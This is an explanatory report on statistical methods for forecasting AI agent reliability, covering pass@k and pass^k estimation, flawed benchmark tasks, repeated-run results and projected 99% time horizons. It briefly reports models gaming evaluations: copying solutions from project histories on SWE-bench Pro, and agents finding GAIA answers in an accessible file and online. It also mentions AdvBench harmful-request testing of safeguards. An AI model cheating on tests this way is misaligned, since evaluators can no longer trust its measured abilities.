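*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for the lenient measure, pass@k. Earlier researchers had mostly calculated pass@k for small k, fitted a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes and extended it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues point out that estimates for different k from the same runs aren't independent, and that the results may follow a straight line only at values of k larger than those tested. Some of the extended lines predicted success rates above 100%.

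They instead fit a beta-binomial model directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, and they choose which problem to try next as results arrive. They always pick the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Problems that a model solves easily add almost nothing to the uncertainty about pass@1,000, since the model will almost certainly solve them at least once in 1,000 tries.

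They tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from competitive programming, mathematics and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models' safeguards. They hid most of the attempts, predicted pass@k for k from 10 to 1,000, and compared the predictions with the full records. Their predictions were the closest to the true values across the models and datasets.

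This method also works for no-failure questions if success and failure are swapped, so that pass@k becomes the chance of at least one failure in k trials. AdvBench needs no swap because an attacker's success is already the safeguard's failure, and the chance that the safeguard holds through k attacks is one minus pass@k. For other tasks, extra runs go to the tasks the system has failed least under the swapped rule. That makes sense for a long run of trials. Over 1,000 trials, a task with a p of 0.9 has no realistic chance of a clean record, while raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises that chance from 37% to 90%.

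The method assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, so it does not cover agents that learn from earlier failures or attackers who adapt their prompts. Even with unlimited data, the fitted curve need not match the true distribution of success rates. Kazdan and colleagues also had difficulty showing how much their way of choosing problems helped on the real data. In simulations, this way of choosing helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones. With 10,000 attempts per problem, they could not check success rates much below one in 10,000, but an AI company with millions of users has to worry about rarer events.

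Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that with n runs per task, success counts pooled across tasks do not generally determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks. By symmetry, the same holds for pass^k. With one run per task, an evaluator learns only the average success rate, which would be the same for an agent that always fails a fixed tenth of the tasks and for one that fails every task a tenth of the time. A second run per task would distinguish these two agents, but other pairs would still look identical. Fitting a beta curve selects one of many possible distributions, and the data can't be used to check whether it is the right one.

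Singh and Singh measured the size of the problem with some of the same 10,000-attempt records. For Llama-3-8B, a small, older model from Meta, estimates based on 16 attempts per mathematics problem could put the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts anywhere between 0.09% and 17%. In the full record it was 6.7%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 6.6% and 6.8%.

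The beta-binomial forecast did worst on a set of 127 school mathematics problems. Llama-3-70B solved all but one at least a fifth of the time, and solved the other in 13 of 10,000 attempts. That one problem accounted for nearly all the failures after 1,000 attempts. The forecast's smooth curve could not represent a single outlier, so it understated the chance of failure by a factor of more than 85.

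Their results also provide a bound that needs no curve. Let s be the share of tasks that a system completes in every one of n runs. Leaving aside sampling error in s, for any k above n,

$$s^{k/n} \le \text{pass}^k \le s$$

The upper limit holds because a system that succeeds in all k trials has also succeeded in the first n. The lower limit again follows from Jensen's inequality. If a system succeeds in all ten runs on 60% of tasks, its pass^20 is between 36% and 60%, which is informative, but its pass^100 is between 0.6% and 60%, a range too wide to be useful.

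Typical errors are smaller than these limits allow. Tironi and colleagues tested their own version of the beta-binomial method on pass^k itself, using 104 model-benchmark pairs with 80 recorded runs per task. Their method can blend up to four beta curves, though one was enough in 95% of cases. With ten runs per task, its estimates of pass^60 differed from the value based on all 80 runs by an average of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the plug-in estimate. The plug-in method needed about 30 runs per task to do as well.

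Estimates from benchmarks with few tasks are much less certain. On a mathematics contest with 30 problems and five runs of each, Tironi and colleagues got 95% intervals for pass^60 that were about 30 points wide on average. They tested only mathematics and science questions, where one attempt can't affect the next.

It seems reasonable to trust a fitted curve up to perhaps five times the number of trials the evaluator has run, and to treat a fiftyfold extrapolation as little better than a guess. When k is no greater than n, Tironi and colleagues recommend the group-counting formula instead of a fitted curve.

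### Defective test items

These formulas attribute every recorded failure to the system, but some failures are caused by faulty tests. If a task rejects every correct answer, its p is zero however capable the system is. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are like this, pass^k cannot exceed 95%, and the chance of completing the whole benchmark without a failure is zero.

Defects can be common even in widely used tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks from real software projects. Hidden tests check whether a model has made the requested change without breaking anything else. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and human-supervised software agents then judged 200 of them, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. Human engineers, five per task, counted 249 broken tasks, or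 34.1%.

The audit found four main defects. Some tests require details that are not in the instructions, such as a particular way of writing the code. Some instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce, and others point towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth defect raises scores rather than lowering them, because some tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass.

The best score had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, though no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Lax tests explain only part of the difference. The agent-assisted review listed them as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, which leaves about 170 tasks with defects that should make them harder. A model that scores 80.3% fails only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least two dozen of those 170.

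A model might pass a broken task by guessing what the hidden tests require, or by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. Because models can sometimes pass broken tasks, a forecaster can't find the highest achievable score by subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100%.

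Tasks that a model can pass by guessing are especially damaging to strict scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and ten of them have ambiguous instructions that an otherwise flawless agent interprets correctly half the time. The agent averages 95% on single trials, but its chance of passing all 100 tasks in one attempt is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Anyone forecasting a perfect score on a benchmark should therefore first look for published audits and check whether the resolution criteria exclude tasks found to be defective.

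A newer benchmark is not necessarily reliable. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older coding test, but the July audit withdrew that recommendation.

Grading errors cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct attempts at random, a flawless agent has only a 37% chance of being marked correct on all 100 trials in a set of 100. Errors of that size also help explain why evaluators report time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate) for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%.

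## What repeated runs of current AI systems show

Li and colleagues ran 18 models on the same 507 business tasks, 20 times each, which is enough to compare the formulas for repeated success without failure with the models' actual results.

The benchmark, THINKINGBOX-BENCH, came out in August 2026 and was later revised. Its tasks come from five invented organisations: an online shop, a travel firm, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consultancy's IT and personnel desk. A typical task takes four to nine actions, such as finding a booking, checking the company's policy and changing the dates. Every attempt at a task starts with the same request and a fresh copy of the database. A second language model plays the customer or employee, so the rest of the conversation varies. Connection errors and crashes count as failures.

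Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.50%, and succeeded on all 20 attempts at 241 of the 507 tasks. If every task had a 66.50% success rate and attempts were independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row on a given task would be $0.665^{20}$, or about 0.03%, and the model would probably not have a perfect record on any task.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Mixed results | Tasks never passed | Published pass^20 |
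|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 | 47.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 | 30.62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 | 22.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 102 (20.1%) | 347 | 58 | 25.36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 | 46.89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 | 17.60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 44 (8.7%) | 386 | 77 | 11.75% |
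| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 70 (13.8%) | 215 | 222 | 15.53% |

The difference comes from variation between tasks. Opus 5 passed every run on nearly half the tasks, failed every run on a fifth, and had mixed results on the remaining third. Very few tasks had a pass rate close to its 66.50% average.

Differences between the five organisations explain little of this. Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts for the shop and 50% for the travel firm. But if every task had the average success rate for its organisation, we would expect about 1.5 perfect records, far fewer than the actual 241. Most of the relevant variation is between tasks for the same organisation.

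Broken tasks aren't the main explanation either. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks on every attempt, while Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, failed only 31 on every attempt. So Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of the tasks that Astra never solved.

The published pass^20 is a plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts 36% as much as a task with 20. Li and colleagues chose this estimate over the group-counting formula because it makes weak models easier to tell apart. The share of tasks with 20 successes is the better figure for a no-failure threshold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share is 16.2%, compared with the published 22.00%. For Opus 5, the two figures are identical. The plug-in formula could produce that match only if none of the 160 tasks with mixed results came close to a perfect record, so Li and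 colleagues probably calculated the Opus 5 figure by counting perfect records.

### Similar averages, very different records

Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a percentage point apart on pass@1, but Astra solved 231 tasks on every run, while Kimi-K3 solved 68. However, Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once, 476 compared with Astra's 360.

Sol's apparent lead over Astra in pass@1 may not be real, because their 95% intervals overlap (59% to 65% for Sol and 54% to 62% for Astra). In the published pass^20, Astra leads by more than chance can explain, with an interval of 43% to 51% compared with 19% to 25% for Sol.

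Claude Opus 4.6 has about as many perfect records as Kimi-K3, even though its pass@1 is only slightly more than half of Kimi-K3's. Claude's successes are concentrated in the shop tasks, where it succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with only 8% for the insurer.

The simulated customer may cause some of the inconsistency. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the customer's follow-up messages for invented or contradictory facts, and the models flagged 6.3% of them. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined. The flagged share was 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% in those with Opus 5, so the benchmark's measured gap between these two may be slightly too large.

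A high pass@20 is hard to exploit on this kind of work because a company has to identify failed attempts before it can retry them. In an analysis of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 67% looked complete, meaning the agent had changed some records, closed the conversation normally, and received no explicit error from its last tool call.

### How well a beta curve fits

The beta-binomial model from the previous section can be tested on these counts. For each AI model, the test fits a beta curve to pass@1 and the share of perfect records, then uses the curve to predict how many tasks the AI model never passed. The curve also gives the chance that a task with 20 successes would produce 20 more.

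| Model | Never passed, predicted | Never passed, actual | Chance of 20 more successes after 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 149 | 147 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86 | 106 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 67 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 29 | 31 | 68% |

The curve predicts well for Astra and Kimi-K3 but badly for Sol, which has more than three times as many impossible tasks as predicted. Two numbers are enough to fit a beta curve but not to check whether it is the right shape.

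Even so, the last column shows why a prior should come from comparable data. Under a uniform prior, 20 successes in 20 runs give a 51% chance of 20 more, regardless of the system. A perfect record by Opus 5 justifies more confidence than that, because few of its tasks have success rates in the middle of the range. Kimi-K3 has many tasks with success rates around 90% or 95%, and some of them will have reached 20 out of 20 by luck.

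### Other tasks, fewer runs

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found a similar split for an older model, GPT-5. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task in that range, it would have passed fewer than 2% of them on all six runs.

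Agents that operate a computer through its screen show the same pattern. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. In a separate set of three runs per task, its average success rate was 57.6%. Raising that average to the tenth power would predict that the agent solves 0.4% of the tasks in all ten runs.

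To find out why results change between runs, they also switched off the randomness in how three smaller models pick their words. The share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still had a pass^3 well below their average success rate, so their outcomes still varied between runs. This may be because small differences on the screen can change what an agent does.

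Changes to the screen and the instructions had clearer effects on stronger models:

| Agent | Average success rate | Average cubed | pass^3 | pass^3 after cosmetic changes | pass^3 with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 35% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 13% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

The cosmetic changes did not alter the agent's task, but they lowered Sonnet's score by more than five percentage points. A pass^k measured in an unchanging environment may therefore overstate the reliability of a deployed agent, whose screen changes with software updates.

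Ambiguity had a larger effect for GPT-5. When an instruction allows several readings, an agent may choose the expected one in some runs and another reasonable one in others. To write clearer instructions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used information from the programs that grade the tasks. An ordinary user couldn't do that, but could answer the agent's questions. The researchers also gave the agent up to five retries, with a simulated user explaining what had gone wrong, which raised Kimi's pass^3 from 35.7% to 63.4%. This test was more lenient because each "run" could contain several attempts. Retries without an explanation raised pass^3 to 49.6%.

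*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) has only three attempts per task, but its tasks reveal a cause of between-task variation that a forecaster could identify in advance. Each of its 97 tasks is a statistical project in which one analysis may depend on the result of another. For example, an agent might have to check that a measuring instrument is accurate before using its readings to assess a factory process. Across 13 agents, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. An average success rate can't exceed pass@3, so if an agent had the same success rate on every task, its pass^3 could be at most $0.37^3$, or about 5%. The lowest pass^3 among the 13 agents was twice that.

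The agents usually carried on regardless of what the check showed. At comparable points in the projects, they took the right route 92% of the time when the evidence supported continuing and 19% of the time when it didn't. On the 18 tasks that required a different analysis, 11 of the 13 agents never succeeded on all three attempts at the same task. A forecaster could predict many of the failures by knowing which tasks contained a failed check, but not from the overall average alone.

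Which tasks an agent fails can also depend on its instructions, so an agent with a perfect record under one set of instructions may fail under another. When its instructions counted a justified stop as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% at points where it should not continue, but fell from 82% to 67% at points where it should.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

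Rabanser and colleagues claim more broadly that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have produced only small gains in reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, running each task five times. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50.

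Their twelve metrics cover four areas. Consistency is whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs. Robustness is how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules. The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

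For a task with an observed success rate $\hat{p}$, the score for outcome consistency is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

Outcome consistency equals 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to measure reliability separately from capability. Someone who supervises an agent can plan around tasks that it always fails. But the score is a poor guide to whether the agent will meet a no-failure threshold. The weakest model on THINKINGBOX-BENCH, MiniMax-M2.5, failed 504 of the 507 tasks on every run, and by this formula its outcome consistency would be at least 0.99.

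The group's own results show the same effect. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* in late November 2026, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. An agent with 50.3% accuracy scored only 0.55, and the highest score was 0.87, for an agent with 79.0% accuracy. Princeton's *Key Findings* notes that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models could also score as consistent because they repeatedly fail the same tasks.

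The claim of a lag also depends on how the scores are scaled. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the overall reliability score only from 0.69 to 0.87. This is partly because the reliability score has less room to rise. A weak agent gets credit for failing consistently, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 for robustness. More accurate agents tend to be more reliable on this measure, with a rank correlation of just under 0.9.

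The tracker now includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are clearly more accurate than earlier models, but reliability has improved much more slowly, and on GAIA GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. Forecasters should avoid the figures in the first version of the paper, because an error in the consistency formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, and agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to and on public websites. Princeton has since corrected the formula and closed the leaks it found.

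The 15 models do not include Opus 5 or Astra, and the THINKINGBOX-BENCH results for those two suggest the opposite. A simple measure of reliability is the share of tasks a model passes on every run, out of those it passes at least once. That share rose from 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60% for Opus 5. Among OpenAI's models, it was 10% for GPT-5.2, 28% for GPT-5.4, 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64% for Astra. From GPT-5.4 to Astra, pass@1 fell by seven percentage points, but the number of tasks passed on every run rose from 128 to 231.

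Reliability therefore hasn't plateaued across the industry, at least on this kind of work. But not every strong new model shares the improvement. Of the tasks Kimi-K3 has passed at least once, it passes only 14% every time. The lag in reliability fairly describes the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, as measured by their scores, but it's a weak basis for predicting how the next model will do on a no-failure question.

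### From these results to a forecast

A model with a higher pass@1 doesn't always have a higher pass^k. In four of the 15 possible pairs among the six most accurate models on THINKINGBOX-BENCH, the model with the lower pass@1 has more tasks with no failed runs. The model with the best average score on a leaderboard may therefore not be the most likely to meet a no-failure threshold.

The same results also support very different forecasts depending on which tasks the trials use. If Opus 5 attempts one randomly chosen task from the 507 another 20 times, the chance of no failures is a little under 48%. If a new task is chosen at random for each of the 20 trials, much as each customer at a refund desk brings a different case, the chance is 0.03%. The chance of passing all 507 tasks once each is effectively zero, because the model has failed 106 of them every time.

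A company that can choose which tasks to hand over is much more likely to avoid failures. Suppose it gives Opus 5 only the 241 tasks that the model completed in every run. Under the fitted beta curve, Opus 5's average success rate on these tasks is about 99.5%, and its chance of completing 20 of them, picked at random, without a failure is about 90%. For Kimi-K3, which has 68 such tasks, the chance is about 59%.

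Those forecasts optimistically assume that future requests will closely match the tested ones. Li and colleagues' simulated customers are cooperative and never change their minds, and every task has a single correct final state. Real customers will also phrase things differently. On the Princeton tracker, agents lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded.

A model with a pass@1 of 60% could in theory have a pass^20 anywhere from almost zero to 60%. The six leading models on THINKINGBOX-BENCH had pass@1 scores between 57% and 67%, and they passed between 13% and 48% of tasks on all 20 attempts, with a median of about 23%. If a forecaster has only a similar pass@1 score for similar office tasks, that median is a reasonable starting estimate for pass^20, but the range is wide enough that they should look for repeated-run data before relying on it. Even two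 or three runs per task would help more than a more precise pass@1 estimate.

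## Projecting when a reliability bar will be crossed

Repeated runs show how often a current model gets through many trials without a failure, but most forecasting questions are about models that don't exist yet. To predict when models will meet a strict reliability bar, a forecaster needs a measure of progress that covers several years and can be calculated for both lenient and strict success rates. The usual choice is the time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs.

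Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The 170 tasks ranged from one-second questions to projects of up to 30 hours. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and for each model the researchers fitted the curve

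$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the task's length for a human. The two fitted numbers are h, the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, a formula that METR (2026) spells out:

$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

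Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86. Its predicted chance of success is 86% on a 15-minute task, 80% on a 24-minute task and 14% on a 16-hour task. These figures need not hold for any single task. For example, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed another third.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Progress since 2024 looks faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which the calculations below use unless otherwise noted.

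### The gap between 50% and 80%

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was also about fivefold for GPT-5, released later that year, but about twice as large for two of Anthropic's later models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | about 26 min | 5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | about 27 min | 11 times |
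| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 times |

At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 could complete tasks twice as long as GPT-5 could, but at 80% the two were about level. A forecaster who tracked only the 50% figure would have seen capability double and missed that it had barely changed at the stricter threshold.

The 50% figures are also much less certain than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

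Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so any gap calculated from that figure would be unreliable too.

A new set of measurements published in November 2026 used tasks far longer than those in the old suite, including some that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. The researchers also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

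### Why there is no published 99% horizon

A 50% success rate is a low bar for most paid work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when the Mythos Preview result came out. He added that nobody has data at 95% or 99% and that nobody knows whether the curves will continue at those levels.

METR agrees that the data are missing. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Such tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to measure how long people take on them. The result would also depend much more on the choice of method and on a few broken tasks.

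According to a note METR published in January 2026, measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. That is close to the 299 trials without a failure needed to establish a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

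METR nevertheless expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. This similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and aren't separate measurements. A model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the new successes flatten the whole curve. The January note describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought that the researchers included to check the 50% result.

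A better argument for parallel trends comes from METR's test of how well about a dozen types of curve predict results on tasks held back from the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope β for every model predicted best. If β really is the same for all models, the horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. But the test mostly shows that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model, and it included hardly any tasks that could distinguish a 98% success rate from 99%.

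### Deriving a 99% horizon

Without measurements, a forecaster has to assume a shape for the curve. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given no fatal error so far, stays the same throughout the task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents have a roughly constant hazard rate, which would give each agent a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Task length here means the time a human would need, not the time the agent takes.

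The reasoning behind it is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them ruins the whole. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the length at which that chance equals p is $-\ln p/\lambda$. The hazard rate cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

$$\frac{\text{99\% horizon}}{\text{50\% horizon}} = \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx \frac{1}{69}$$

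The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. The gap in the 2025 paper is larger, at fivefold, which suggests that the model overestimates how often AI agents succeed on short tasks.

The other derivation uses the logistic curve. In the horizon formula, the bracket $(1/p - 1)$ is 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%. A fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons means that $4^{1/\beta} = 5$, so 1/β is $\ln 5/\ln 4$, or about 1.16. Then

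$$\frac{\text{99\% horizon}}{\text{50\% horizon}} = \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1.16} \approx \frac{1}{207}$$

If the horizons at every success rate double at the same pace, these fractions can be converted into delays. The 99% horizon must grow 69-fold or 207-fold to match today's 50% horizon, which requires 6.1 or 7.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, this would take about 24 or 31 months.

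| Success rate | Constant hazard: share of 50% horizon | Delay | Logistic, fivefold gap: share of 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 7 months | 1/5 | 9 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 11 months | 1/13 | 15 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 24 months | 1/207 | 31 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 38 months | about 1/3,000 | 46 months |

Engineers call 90% one nine of reliability, 99% two nines, and so on. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving, says that each further nine takes about the same amount of work as the one before. Both curves similarly imply that each further nine takes about the same amount of time. Moving from 99% to 99.9% shrinks the constant-hazard horizon tenfold, which adds a delay of 13 months, and the logistic horizon by a factor of almost 15, which adds 15 or 16 months. Karpathy's rule is about effort rather than time, so it matches these delays only if developers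 put in effort at a steady rate and spend enough of it on reliability.

A 99% horizon still allows some failures, so forecasting a no-failure threshold takes one more step. Under a constant hazard rate, completing 100 one-hour tasks in a row is as likely as completing one 100-hour task (though METR wouldn't count the series as a 100-hour task, since a hundred people could do the pieces in parallel). A 50% chance of completing all 100 tasks therefore comes 6.6 doublings, or 27 months, after a 50% chance of completing one. Under the logistic curve, the wait is 33 months. Both figures apply when each trial draws a new task at random, but the wait is shorter if the question repeats a single task.

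### How much the choice of curve matters

The logistic derivation is very sensitive to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. With a fourfold gap, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, and the delay is 27 months. With a tenfold gap, like the one for Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/2,060 of the 50% horizon, and the delay is 44 months. The projection therefore depends heavily on whether the recent tenfold gaps are real.

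The gaps between models' 50% and 80% time horizons are probably exaggerated. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve flattens. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To measure this effect, METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 after changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about ten to a little over four.

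Across recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Errors in the task lengths also widen the gap. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and where researchers had to guess the length, about 80% of guesses fall within a factor of four. METR estimated how much this noise distorts the horizons by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The gaps in the last column come from METR's results for Opus 4.6.

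| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic, uncorrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Standard logistic, noise corrected | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling, noise corrected | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Same slope for every model, noise corrected | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |
| Weibull curve, noise corrected | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |

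METR warns against relying heavily on the corrected numbers, and the correction is a bold extrapolation. Still, four quite different curves give a fivefold or sixfold gap, so fivefold remains a reasonable working value for a forecast.

A ceiling on the success rate is a more serious problem at high success rates. The row with a ceiling includes a minimum failure rate of one attempt in 200, however easy the task, which METR based loosely on research into human slips. If such a ceiling exists, no task is short enough for a 99.9% success rate, so the 99.9% horizon is zero. With the slope from the earlier derivation, the 99% horizon falls from 1/207 of the 50% horizon to about 1/460. Half a percentage point of unexplained failures on trivial tasks would have almost no effect on the 50% or 80% horizon, but it delays the projected date for reaching 99% by nearly five months.

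Each of these curves is also based on few tasks. The suite METR used in March 2026 had about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar ones, and none took longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems.

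Kwa and colleagues partly address this problem by pointing out that unusually easy tasks in a suite raise the horizons of all models together, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. This helps with the delays in the table, which depend on the growth rate and the shape of the curve but not on any model's current horizon, though it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the shape.

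Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different weakness by allowing a nonlinear relation between the logarithm of task length and difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

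This currently affects strict bars more than lenient ones. If the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under a constant hazard rate and about 3.5 minutes under the fivefold logistic curve. Both are inside the flat stretch, where a small gain in reliability could raise the 99% horizon from 3 minutes to 30 in far less than the 13 months that steady doubling would take. Progress would then slow to its usual pace. Forecasters therefore have more reason to allow for an early date for 99% success on 20-minute tasks than on four-hour tasks.

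### Recovering from errors

The half-life model assumes that the risk of a fatal error stays constant throughout a task. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes seem to violate this assumption, and newer agents correct themselves more often. Kwa and colleagues reviewed failed runs and found that in 12 of 31 failures, an older version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did this in 2 of 32 failures, although it abandoned the task too early in 16.

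An agent's ability to recover from mistakes doesn't by itself refute the constant-hazard model, because the hazard rate includes only errors that the agent fails to repair. An agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten has a lower hazard rate, but that rate could still be constant. The assumption fails if the rate changes during the task, for example because an agent that has worked for an hour without failing has understood the problem and is less likely to fail later.

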